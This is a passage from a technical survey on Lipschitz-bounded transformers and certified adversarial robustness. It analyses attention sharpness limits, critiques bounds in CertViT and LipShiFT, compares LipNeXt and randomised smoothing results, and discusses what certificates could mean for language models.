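The argument also requires the network to have a finite Lipschitz constant to divide by, and dot-product attention has one only when its inputs are bounded. It does not show that a network built from particular 1-Lipschitz layers can represent the rescaled function.

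### Retrieving one token among many

Suppose the answer to a question depends on one token in a long text, and an attention layer has to find it. In cosine attention, every score lies between −τ and τ. The largest weight that one of n tokens can receive is

1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−2τ)).

With 1,000 tokens, the largest attention weight a token can get is about 0.7% at τ = 1 and 91% at τ = 4.6. At τ = 1, a token can get half the weight only if there are at most eight tokens.

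These figures describe the best case, in which all the other keys point directly away from the query. Those keys then share a single direction, so every query gives them equal weight. If the other keys are at right angles to the query, τ = 4.6 gives the matching token only 9% of the weight, and reaching 90% requires a τ of about 9.1.

Raising τ raises the layer's Lipschitz bound. Suppose no rescaled query, key or value vector moves by more than δ. Each score then changes by at most 2τδ, and to first order the attention weights change by at most 2τδ in total. The values have length at most 1, so the output moves by at most (1 + 2τ)δ, which is 3δ at τ = 1 and 10.2δ at τ = 4.6. If all the attention layers in a 12-layer network needed τ = 4.6 rather than τ = 1, the product rule could raise the network's bound by up to a factor of 3.4¹², or about 2.4 million.

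The Lipschitz bound needed for sharp attention grows slowly with the length of the text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the score gap required to keep a fixed share of the softmax weight on a few tokens grows logarithmically with the number of tokens. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises the τ needed for 90% of the weight from 4.6 to 8.0 in the best case, and the layer's bound from about 10 to 17. A network can therefore have a few sharp layers and still keep a useful Lipschitz bound, but a deep stack of them would make the bound too large. *SharpDraft* (2026) describes an existing way to keep attention sharp as the text gets longer, which is to multiply the queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the token count.

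Trained models suggest that not every attention head has to be sharp. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest attention scores in Google's Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average spread, 5.7, allows at most 7% of the attention on one token, while the widest, 14.8, allows more than 99%. They also proved that the spread is at most twice the product of the spectral norms of the query and key matrices and the norms of the token vectors. Sharp dot-product attention therefore needs large query and key weights or large token vectors, which also increase its Lipschitz bound.

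Much of the conflict comes from softmax, which never gives a token zero weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* analyses α-entmax, a family of alternatives that can. With α = 2, a token whose score leads all the others by at least 1 gets all the weight, however many other tokens there are. This version projects the scores onto the set of valid weights, so its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most 1, compared with 1/2 for softmax. Sharp selection therefore does not in itself require a steep function, although a bound for the whole layer would still have to cover the products with the tokens.

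### Language models with normalised queries and keys

Several recent language models use QK norm, which normalises queries and keys and then multiplies them by learned gains. They show how transformers behave when attention scores cannot grow with the size of the tokens, although these models are not Lipschitz-bounded.

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data. Adding QK norm and moving the normalisation layers in the Llama 3 design lowered the score on a test with 32,000-token inputs by 3.8 points. The reverse change to the Olmo 3 design raised it by 6 points. QK norm accounted for most of the effect, and training loss predicted these differences poorly.

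*QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports lower training loss with QK norm than with a method that shrinks the weights whenever an attention score exceeds a threshold. In *nGPT* (2024), QK norm made no difference at text lengths seen in training but helped on longer texts.

The losses that Bertsch and colleagues found may be due more to QK norm removing the length of each query than to its cap on the scores. Without QK norm, a model could use that length to make attention sharper for some tokens than for others. The cap probably does not explain the losses, because with gains of 1 and 128 features per head, a common size, scores can still range from −11.3 to 11.3. In the best case, this range is enough to put nearly all the weight on one of 32,000 tokens.

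### What the approximation theorem covers

For a transformer made of 1-Lipschitz layers, the question that rescaling leaves open is which functions it can represent. Furuya and colleagues answer part of it for their gradient-descent attention. Their theorem concerns functions of a query token and a context. The query is a vector from a closed and bounded set, and the context is a probability distribution over the same set. A text of n tokens corresponds to a distribution with weight 1/n on each token. The function must return a single number and satisfy two conditions:

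- For every fixed context, it is 1-Lipschitz in the query under the Euclidean norm.
- For every fixed query, it is C-Lipschitz in the context under the Wasserstein-1 distance, where C is any positive number chosen in advance.

For any such function and any error ε between 0 and 1, there is a network that satisfies the same two conditions and differs from the function by at most ε on every query and context. The network first uses an affine map to send the tokens into a space of any dimension. It then applies any number of attention and feed-forward layers and returns a weighted sum of the query's final features.

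The theorem sets no limit on the network's width or depth, and it does not show that training would find the right weights. The design also does not enforce the two conditions, because the first and last linear maps can have any norm. Furuya and colleagues instead restrict the theorem to networks that meet both conditions, so anyone who trained a network of this design would still have to prove that it meets them.

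They also don't settle the case of functions with several outputs, which matters because most classifiers need one score per class. One could approximate each score with a separate network. But if two scores are each 1-Lipschitz in the query, a perturbation δ can shrink the gap between them by up to 2‖δ‖, compared with √2 · ‖δ‖ if the vector of scores is 1-Lipschitz as a whole. The certified radius for changes to the query would therefore be 29% smaller at the same margin.

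The condition on the context matters most for retrieval. With C = 10 and 1,000 tokens, replacing one token with another at distance 2 can change the output by at most 10 × 2/1,000, or 0.02. For that replacement to change the output by 1, C must be at least 500, and this minimum grows in proportion to the length of the text. The theorem shows that this kind of attention loses no expressive power among functions that satisfy the limits, but retrieval from arbitrarily long contexts falls outside them for any fixed C.

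### Functions that depend on single tokens

Single tokens also have less effect in standard transformers as the input gets longer. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) describes earlier Lipschitz bounds for transformers without LayerNorm, which show that flipping one of n input bits changes the output at any other position by at most a constant times 1/n. With fixed weights and a finite vocabulary, attention scores are bounded, so each token's attention weight is of order 1/n, and the rest of the network can enlarge the change only by a fixed factor. As n grows, the gap between the output scores for inputs with an even number of 1s and those with an odd number shrinks towards zero. Parity is therefore hard for these networks because attention averages away the effect of each bit, even though a 1-Lipschitz function could compute it.

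The bounds also imply that transformers should struggle with much simpler functions, such as returning the first bit of the list, yet transformers learn that function well. LayerNorm is one way around the bounds. If two inputs lead to activations that differ by 1/n, and the spread of those activations is also about 1/n, dividing by the spread restores a difference of constant size. The layer then has a slope of order n, so no fixed Lipschitz constant holds for every n.

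*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if ε, the small constant inside LayerNorm, is above zero, no fixed transformer can compute any non-constant function of its input bits with a fixed margin at every length. However, inputs may have to be extremely long before this limit matters. For two layers and ε = 10⁻⁵, the paper's bound on one bit's effect contains a factor of about 10 billion divided by the input length. In the paper's experiments, transformers reliably learned both the first bit and the majority of the bits at moderate lengths, but not parity.

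Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, give a similar limit for masked attention. In a transformer with L layers, one changed token other than the last can move the final output by at most a constant times

(ln n)^(L−1) / n.

They construct transformers that reach this rate, so the bound cannot be improved in general. It rules out arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length if the model must keep a fixed margin between its top two scores. But with 12 layers, the formula above grows until n is about 60,000 and drops back below 1 only beyond about 5 × 10¹⁷ tokens.

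These theorems apply to transformers with no deliberate limit on their Lipschitz constant, so they do not show that imposing one further reduces what a transformer can compute. A tight limit does make the dilution matter at much shorter input lengths. A cosine layer with τ = 1 can give one token half its attention weight only for inputs of up to eight tokens, whereas the widest score spread in Gemma 2B would allow this for up to about 2.6 million.

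### Separating the causes of lost accuracy

A constrained transformer may perform badly because no permitted weights solve the task, because a loose bound restricts the weights more than robustness requires, or because training fails to find permitted weights that would work. More data or a better optimiser can help only in the last case.

Newhouse and colleagues' language model with a bound of 10 lost nearly half the baseline's accuracy, partly because its expressive power is limited. Its weight limit of 1 keeps attention scores close to the range from −1 to 1, so near the end of a 1,024-token text, no head can put much more than 1% of its attention on a single token. Evidence suggests that a Lipschitz bound doesn't limit image classifiers without attention in the same way, since Béthune and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz network fitted random labels almost perfectly.

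The evidence on loose bounds is less direct. A designer who has to keep the product of layer constants small must reject any network whose true constant is small but whose computed bound is large. Using the older constant of 1 for softmax instead of 1/2 in each of 12 layers can inflate the computed bound by a factor of up to 4,096. To measure how much accuracy is lost, one could train two transformers to the same measured sensitivity, require only one to keep its computed bound small, and compare their accuracy.

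There is good evidence that optimisation matters. Béthune and colleagues prove that as an unconstrained classifier's cross-entropy loss approaches zero, its Lipschitz constant goes to infinity. In their handwritten-digit test, the spectral norms of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed around 99%. Weight growth can therefore reduce the usual loss without improving accuracy, but a constrained network cannot reduce its loss this way.

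Parity shows how a function can be representable but hard to learn. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes parity on long inputs, tiny random changes to its weights usually destroy the solution. They trained transformers on lists of 4 to 30 bits and found that this fragility grew steadily with length. In transformers trained to compute the majority bit, the first bit or the mean, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew. Fragility also stayed low for parity, even at a length of about 300, when the model wrote down the parity of each successive prefix, so that each step depended only on the previous answer and one new bit.

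Dividing the attention scores by a smaller temperature T makes attention more selective but can make training harder. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradients can then grow like 1/T. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) describes a model with QK norm that failed to learn retrieval even though its possible range of scores was wide enough for confident retrieval. Poor retrieval in a constrained transformer therefore does not by itself show that its Lipschitz bound is too strict. That conclusion also requires checking whether the model's score range permits the attention weights that the task needs.

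## Certified accuracy achieved so far on images

Most certified accuracies for transformers and transformer-like networks come from image classification. Unless stated otherwise, the certificates below use the Euclidean norm and a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. At this radius, transformers that keep attention have lower certified accuracy than convolutional networks, and the best results come from networks without attention.

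### CertViT

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) starts from a pretrained vision transformer, because training a large transformer from scratch under a Lipschitz constraint takes a lot of compute. It first replaces the model's dot-product attention with L2 attention, which has a finite Lipschitz constant for tokens of any size, and trains the new attention layers while the rest of the encoder stays frozen. Across 14 ImageNet models, this lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

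They then adjust each weight matrix by alternating between two steps. One step moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest weights to zero. The other changes the weights so that the layer again roughly reproduces its outputs from the pretrained network. Adjusting a layer requires only that layer's recorded inputs and outputs, so all the layers can be adjusted in parallel. A final round of ordinary training recovers some of the lost accuracy. The shrinking step reduces the sum of the absolute weights, which is usually a very loose upper bound on the spectral norm.

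The table gives the results for small vision transformers. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of slightly larger photographs. The MNIST row uses a radius of 1.58.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Certified accuracy | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.1 million | 98.6% | 97.8% | 54.5% | 10¹³ | 1.2 |
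| CIFAR-10 | 4.1 million | 81.4% | 75.1% | 33.1% | 10¹⁷ | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.9 million | 55.3% | 46.2% | 9.1% | 10¹⁵ | 12.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.1 million | 42.4% | 36.3% | 2.3% | 10²⁸ | 13.2 |

The same method worked much better on a small convolutional network, which reached 81.2% clean and 69.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, Gupta and Verma applied the method to models with 5 to 278 million parameters. Constraining the weights lowered clean accuracy by another 4 to 6 points, but only the two smallest models had nonzero certified accuracy. ViT-T/16 reached 57.9% clean and 21.7% certified accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 10.9, and DeiT-T reached 67.2% and 17.3% with a bound of 13.6. The next smallest bound was 72.9, which requires a margin of about 14.6 to certify an image, compared with 2.2 at a bound of 10.9. For the largest standard vision transformer, the bound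 was still 1.7 × 10⁹.

### Whether CertViT's bounds hold

Gupta and Verma state that L2 attention's guarantee requires queries and keys to share a matrix. They appear to have met this condition, because their ViT-B/8 shrank from 86.4 to 78.8 million parameters, and removing one 768 × 768 matrix from each of its 12 blocks accounts for about 7.1 million of that 7.6 million drop.

Normalisation is a more serious problem. Gupta and Verma describe how they bound the patch embedding, attention and feed-forward layers, but they never mention LayerNorm, which is in every block of a pretrained vision transformer. For the Swin models, they write that everything except the attention stays the same. A single LayerNorm with typical settings can stretch distances by a factor of 316, so a bound of 10.9 that leaves out about two dozen of these layers is not valid for the network.

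The reported bounds are also surprisingly small for L2 attention. A bound of 10.9 over 12 blocks allows an average factor of 1.22 per block. Because the residual connection adds 1 to the attention layer's own bound, that bound must average less than 0.22. For 197 tokens and weight matrices of norm 1, the bound of Kim and colleagues is about 24 for a single head. The weights would have to reduce this by a factor of more than 100, unless the patch embedding or the final layer shrinks distances enough to compensate. Either attention contributes very little to these models or the calculation leaves something out.

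CertViT's certified accuracies are therefore doubtful, including the two on ImageNet. Its accuracies under attack don't depend on the bound, and they improved only modestly. ViT-T/16's accuracy under attack rose from 28.2% to 32.4% on 1,000 test images.

### One-Lipschitz attention compared with fixed mixing

The most useful test of a certified vision transformer is in an appendix to *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), a paper about convolutional networks. The paper introduced LiResNet, which tightens the bound on the residual block by moving the nonlinear function outside it. The remaining block, x + Conv(x), is a single linear operation, so power iteration can estimate its Lipschitz constant directly.

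This matters most in deep networks. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three designs of equal width.

| Blocks | Plain convolutional | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | Failed to train | 60.1% | 66.6% |

The paper also changes the training loss. GloRo's loss separates the correct class from the runner-up, but the runner-up keeps changing when there are many classes. Early in training on Tiny ImageNet, it changed between consecutive passes through the data for more than 30% of images. The new loss, EMMA, separates the correct class from all the wrong classes at once. For each wrong class, it requires only the robustness radius the model has already achieved, capped at the target radius.

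Hu and colleagues then tested transformers with the same loss. They removed everything without a finite Lipschitz constant and replaced attention with the layer from *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*. This transformer reached a certified accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.4% on CIFAR-100. Replacing the attention with a spatial MLP, which mixes patches using learned weights that don't depend on the image, raised these figures to 62.6% and 33.7%. Also making the residual feed-forward layers linear raised them to 63.3% and 36.5%. LiResNet reached 66.3% and 37.8% at the same width and depth. The paper does not give clean accuracies for the transformers.

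Attention scored six points lower than fixed mixing on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues suspect the main cause is the loose bound on attention's Lipschitz constant rather than attention itself, since they could compute the constants of LiResNet's convolutions almost exactly. They also tried L2 attention, but it was not competitive.

### LipShiFT

LipShiFT builds on ShiftViT, a vision transformer that replaces attention with fixed shifts, which move some features of each patch to a neighbouring patch. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it needs no learned weights and never increases the distance between two inputs. LipShiFT replaces ShiftViT's normalisation with CenterNorm and its feed-forward layers with LiResNet's linear residual convolutions. Its activation function, MinMax, sorts pairs of features and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

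LipShiFT, with 49 million parameters, reached 71.8% clean and 63.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 43.3% and 34.1% on CIFAR-100, and 36.2% and 28.1% on Tiny ImageNet. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training data raised the CIFAR-10 figures to 73.6% and 65.2%. The network's Lipschitz bound also rose, from 192 to 427, so its margins must have grown by a larger factor.

These certified accuracies are probably somewhat too high. Menon, Franco and Günnemann multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate. Dropout randomly switches off features during training but does nothing at test time, so it doesn't justify lowering the trained network's bound. At a dropout rate of 0.6, this step makes every certified radius 2.5 times as large. In their experiments, that rate gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy, and they attribute the high certified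 accuracy to the scaling. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 65.0%, which is consistent with the certified 63.2% but doesn't prove it.

LipShiFT's certified accuracy is much higher than CertViT's, but the paper's size comparison is wrong. *LipShiFT* lists CertViT's models at ten times their actual size and describes its own Tiny ImageNet network as nearly half as large as CertViT's, when it is more than five times as large.

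### LipNeXt's orthogonal weights

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, takes the idea of fixed shifts much further. All its weight matrices except the final classification layer are square and orthogonal, so multiplying by them preserves distances. An ordinary gradient step would make the matrices no longer orthogonal, so many earlier networks learned unconstrained matrices and converted them to orthogonal ones throughout training, which took a lot of computation.

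LipNeXt instead moves along the set of orthogonal matrices, which mathematicians call a manifold. It removes the part of the gradient that points away from this set, then updates the matrix W by

W_new = W · exp(A),

where A is a small matrix computed from the gradient with Aᵀ = −A. For any such A, exp(A) is a rotation, so W stays orthogonal. Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, but large networks need small learning rates, which keep A small. LipNeXt therefore uses only the first few terms of the series

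exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

and adds more terms when A is larger.

Cutting off the series introduces small errors. In two dimensions, approximating a rotation of 0.03 radians by I + A + A²/2 lengthens every vector by about one part in ten million. The errors all have the same sign, so over 100,000 steps they would add up to about 1%. To remove them, LipNeXt resets all the singular values to 1 after each pass through the data. It also regularly goes back several steps and applies only half of the accumulated rotation, which stabilises training. Without the reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%, and without the halving it fell to 72.4%.

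Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt's guarantee also depends on numerical precision, because the model is trained in a 16-bit format. A 32-block network applies 64 large matrix multiplications. If rounding left each matrix with a spectral norm of 1.001, the network's Lipschitz constant could reach 1.07, and the certificates would overstate the radius by up to 7%. Computing an upper bound on the norms of the trained weights could avoid this.

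### The shift module and its uniqueness theorem

At each position on the image grid, LipNeXt splits the features into five groups. Four groups move one position up, down, left or right and wrap around at the edges, while the fifth stays in place. By default, a quarter of the features move. An orthogonal matrix mixes them all before the shift, and its inverse undoes the mixing afterwards, so each block can move different combinations of features.

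If no features move, the network combines information from different positions only in the final pooling step, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 53.6%. Moving all the features gives 67.4%, perhaps because the network loses information about their original positions. Learned position embeddings help for a similar reason, and removing them lowers certified accuracy to 72.1%.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that treat each feature separately and wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its kernel, the small grid of weights it slides across the image, has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution then shifts its input, flipping the sign if the entry is −1.

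The printed proof has a gap. It shows that the kernel's entries sum to 1 or −1 and that their squares sum to 1, then concludes that only one entry can be non-zero. But the entries 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also meet both conditions. On an image three pixels wide, a one-row kernel with these entries preserves all distances, so the theorem is false for kernels as wide as the image.

A kernel that is small compared with the image can preserve distances only if it has a single non-zero entry. To preserve distances, a kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several non-zero entries, a copy could be shifted so that its first non-zero entry, in reading order, lay over the original's last. No other non-zero entries would overlap, so the dot product would be the product of these two entries, which is not zero, and the kernel would not be orthogonal to that copy. The argument works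 whenever the kernel is at most about half as wide and half as high as the image, which covers a 3 × 3 kernel on a 16 × 16 grid.

Under the theorem, a 1-Lipschitz network can still use layers other than shifts. Convolutions that mix features can also preserve distances, and a 1-Lipschitz layer may shrink distances rather than preserve them.

### The activation function

LipNeXt's activation function, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the features and leaves the rest unchanged. It is 1-Lipschitz, and unlike ReLU, its slope is never zero, so it preserves the length of small changes to its input.

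With β = 1/2, the activation can do everything MinMax can, because the surrounding orthogonal matrices can learn the rotations needed to sort a pair. For example, rotating (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives half the difference and half the sum, each multiplied by √2, or about (−1.41, 2.83). Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives (3, 1), the same pair in sorted order. The default, β = 3/4, certified 73.2% of CIFAR-10, compared with 72.7% for MinMax.

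### LipNeXt's results

The table compares results on CIFAR-10. BRONet is a convolutional network from 2025 with orthogonal layers. Only the model in the last row was trained with extra images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 4.1 million | 75.1% | 33.1%, with a doubtful bound |
| Transformer with one-Lipschitz attention | Not given | Not given | 56.6% |
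| GloRo, convolutional | 2 million | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| LipShiFT | 49 million | 71.8% | 63.2%, probably too high |
| LiResNet | 49 million | 81.3% | 66.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |

At similar size, LipNeXt is only slightly better than BRONet. The larger network does worse than the smaller one at a radius of 108/255 (43.3% compared with 45.9%), and Hu and colleagues found that enlarging it further lowered certified accuracy until they added generated images. The amount of training data therefore limits certified accuracy on small datasets. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy.

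On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and for a radius of 1, which is more common in work on randomised smoothing.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
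| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than that of a BRONet with 23 times fewer parameters, although the BRONet was trained on extra images. The improvement at radius 1 is much clearer. Both LipNeXt networks have low clean accuracy by ImageNet standards; the base-size vision transformers in the section on normalisation exceed 82%.

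Certification is harder with many classes. The LiResNet paper compared ImageNet subsets of 100 to 1,000 classes at radius 1. Going from 100 to 1,000 classes lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points, but lowered the certified network's clean and certified accuracy by about 30 points each.

### Width and depth

Hu and colleagues also varied LipNeXt's width and depth on 400 ImageNet classes, again at radius 1. With 32 blocks, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 features raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and a second doubling raised it to 30.0%. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% over the same range, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling quadruples the number of parameters.

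Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, and was almost the same with 128. Among networks with one billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best, but the shallowest and deepest networks were less than two percentage points behind.

LipNeXt still trains with 128 blocks, whereas the plain convolutional network in the LiResNet comparison failed at 18. But scaling raises certified accuracy slowly. On the full ImageNet, going from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at radius 36/255. If every doubling added as much, reaching 50% certified accuracy would take about ten more doublings, or two trillion parameters. Two data points cannot establish this trend, and more training data might change it.

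### Randomised smoothing with vision transformers

Randomised smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant for the network, so it works with standard attention. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) trained ViT-Tiny, a small standard vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2537. The smoothed classifier reached 81.57% accuracy and certified 75.75% of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.05. At the same radius, LoFAST and α,β-CROWN together certified 20% of images for a three-layer vision transformer.

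This result is not directly comparable with LipNeXt's 73.2% at radius 36/255, because 0.05 is about a third of that radius. But every certificate at 36/255 also holds at 0.05, so LipNeXt, a much larger network, certifies at least 73.2% there too, and at least 81.7% with extra images. On ImageNet, according to the LiResNet paper, smoothing methods have higher reported certified accuracy than LiResNet at the same radius.

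At the usual setting, each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of noisy copies sampled also limits the certified radius. If all n copies of an image get the same class, then with 99.9% confidence the true share of votes for that class is at least 0.001^(1/n). With noise of standard deviation 0.25, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of about 0.38 with 100 copies and about 0.95 with 100,000.

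With the usual 100,000 copies per image, certifying 500 ImageNet images takes 50 million runs of the network, which is why many evaluations stop at 500. LiResNet certifies all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. The number of copies grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the permitted failure rate, not exponentially as the LiResNet paper states, so lowering the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number needed for a unanimous vote. Small radii need fewer copies. At 36/255, 21 copies are enough if the vote is unanimous, plus a few to choose the class beforehand, but images with divided votes need many more.

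Randomized smoothing still takes too much computation for large models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes drawing tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input as impractical for models that generate text about images, and studies how far one can reduce that number.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around each input. With uniform noise on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy falls from 86.1% to 81.0% as the radius, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the input, grows from 0.5 to 3. The accuracy of an earlier method with the same kind of noise falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. Such a large improvement needs careful checking, because a certificate from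 a linear approximation is valid only if it accounts for the approximation's error.

### Have transformers matched convolutional networks?

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They regard Lipschitz-bounded transformers as better suited to stable training than to certification. They discuss L2 attention, rescaled attention scores and LipsFormer, but not CertViT or the transformer experiment in the LiResNet paper.

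The judgement is too strong if taken literally. The transformer with one-Lipschitz attention certified 56.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, the standard radius for convolutional networks, compared with 58.3% for BCOP, a small convolutional network from 2019. Smoothed vision transformers also have certificates, so the judgement can only apply to guarantees for the network itself, without smoothing.

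But the transformer is about ten points behind the LiResNet from the same paper and further behind newer networks. Convolutional networks also have substantial certified accuracy at larger radii. AOL, for example, reaches 49.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, and no transformer with attention appears to have a comparable deterministic result on photographs. On ImageNet, the only certified accuracies for transformers with attention are CertViT's, which depend on a doubtful bound. With these qualifications, the judgement stands, and no later result appears to overturn it.

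### Whether a network without attention answers the question

LipNeXt keeps a vision transformer's grid of patches, position embeddings and stack of identical blocks. It has no attention, normalisation layers or residual connections, so it avoids the three main obstacles to bounding a transformer's Lipschitz constant. Its results show that a network with two billion parameters can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and still learn a useful amount from ImageNet, but they are weak evidence about whether a transformer could do the same.

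LipNeXt differs from attention mainly in how it moves information. Its shifts carry features between the same positions for every image. On a 16 × 16 grid with wrapping edges, information takes 16 blocks to reach the furthest position. Attention can connect any two patches in one layer, and which patches it connects depends on their content. This dependence also makes attention's Lipschitz constant hard to control.

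This flexibility may not outweigh its drawbacks for classifying photographs. In the LiResNet paper's experiment, fixed mixing beat one-Lipschitz attention by six points of certified accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from attention itself and how much from its loose bound. A better test would add attention with a much tighter bound to a network like LipNeXt and compare the result with the original network at equal size and with the same training data. If attention still lowered certified accuracy, a loose bound would be an unlikely explanation.

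## What a certificate would mean for a large language model

A Lipschitz bound limits the distance between two vectors of scores. People who deploy a language model want to know that no attacker can make it do something harmful. Getting from the bound to that conclusion takes five premises:

1. The model has a finite Lipschitz bound.
2. The bound is small compared with the model's margins.
3. The distance in the guarantee covers the attacks that matter.
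4. The guarantee survives the generation of many tokens.
5. The proved property is the one people want.

### Finite bounds in current models

Many standard language models already have a finite theoretical Lipschitz bound because of their normalisation layers. Emadi's formula gives a bound of about 2.3 × 10⁸ for the example block in the section on normalisation, so the bound for 12 such blocks in sequence is about 10¹⁰⁰.

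Mixture-of-experts models have no finite Lipschitz constant because their outputs can jump. In each layer, a router scores many feed-forward subnetworks, called experts, for every token and uses only the few with the highest scores. When two experts tie, an arbitrarily small change to the token can replace one with the other, which makes the output jump. Rounding causes smaller jumps in every model, so a certificate computed for exact arithmetic has to allow for rounding errors.

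### What a bound of 10 allows

Newhouse and colleagues trained one language model with a Lipschitz bound of 10. They measure changes to the network's input and output by the largest RMS change to any token's vector. At the output, each token's vector holds one score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens.

The word vectors have an RMS norm of at most 1, so replacing one token moves the input by at most 2. A Lipschitz bound of 10 then allows the scores to move by up to 20. But the scores for any two texts already differ by at most 16, because no activation before the final layer has an RMS norm above 1 and the model multiplies its final scores by 8. The Lipschitz bound therefore adds no information about the effect of replacing one token.

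The certificate covers changes much smaller than replacing a word with an unrelated one. The lead of one next token over another depends on their rows in the final weight matrix, and the weight limit keeps the typical length of a row to at most 1. For two rows of length 1 at right angles, a lead of 2.8 is safe if no word vector moves by more than about 0.007. Two unrelated word vectors with an RMS norm of 1 are about 1.4 apart, which is 200 times that distance.

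The choice of norm makes this worse, because the norm measures only the largest change to any token. Replacing one token and rewriting the whole text are therefore both within a distance of 2. A certificate at that distance would prove that the model predicts the same next token after every text of the same length.

Counting the changed tokens gives a much better result. Suppose an attacker replaces the second-to-last token of a 1,024-token text, all weight norms are at most 1, and all attention scores lie between −1 and 1. Then no other token can receive more than 0.72% of the last token's attention. The old token and its replacement can each shift a head's output by at most twice that share, so the output moves by at most 0.029. Each of the 12 attention layers adds 1/72 of this to the last token, and nothing else in the network enlarges the change, so the total stays below 0.005. For the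 same two rows, the lead shrinks by at most 1.5, so a lead of 2.8 survives. If all the norms are 10% too high, which is roughly the case in the trained models, the limit rises to about 3.6.

This calculation works only because each single token in the context has very little effect on the model's output. If a model can find one name in a long document, its answer must depend on that name. The calculation also excludes the last token, because the residual connections carry any change in that token directly to the output.

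### Word vectors and discrete text

A chatbot user can only enter tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A certificate for word vectors covers a ball around each vector, but most points in that ball don't correspond to any token. If the ball contains no other token's vector, the certificate is valid but doesn't protect against any change an attacker could type. The radii that One-Lipschitz Self-Attention achieved on text have this limitation.

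A larger ball around a word's vector can contain words that should change the model's output. For example, "good" and "bad" should get different answers from a sentiment classifier, but word vectors learned from context often put such opposites close together because they occur in similar sentences.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the usual norms do not apply directly to text, because texts are discrete and vary in length. It instead recommends the Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

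### Synonym substitution

One way to keep the set of changes meaningful is to allow only synonym replacements. *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in the space of word vectors. With eight synonyms per word, a 20-word sentence has about 10¹⁹ variants, far too many to test one by one. A verifier can instead enclose each word's synonyms in a small region and bound the network's output over all the regions together.

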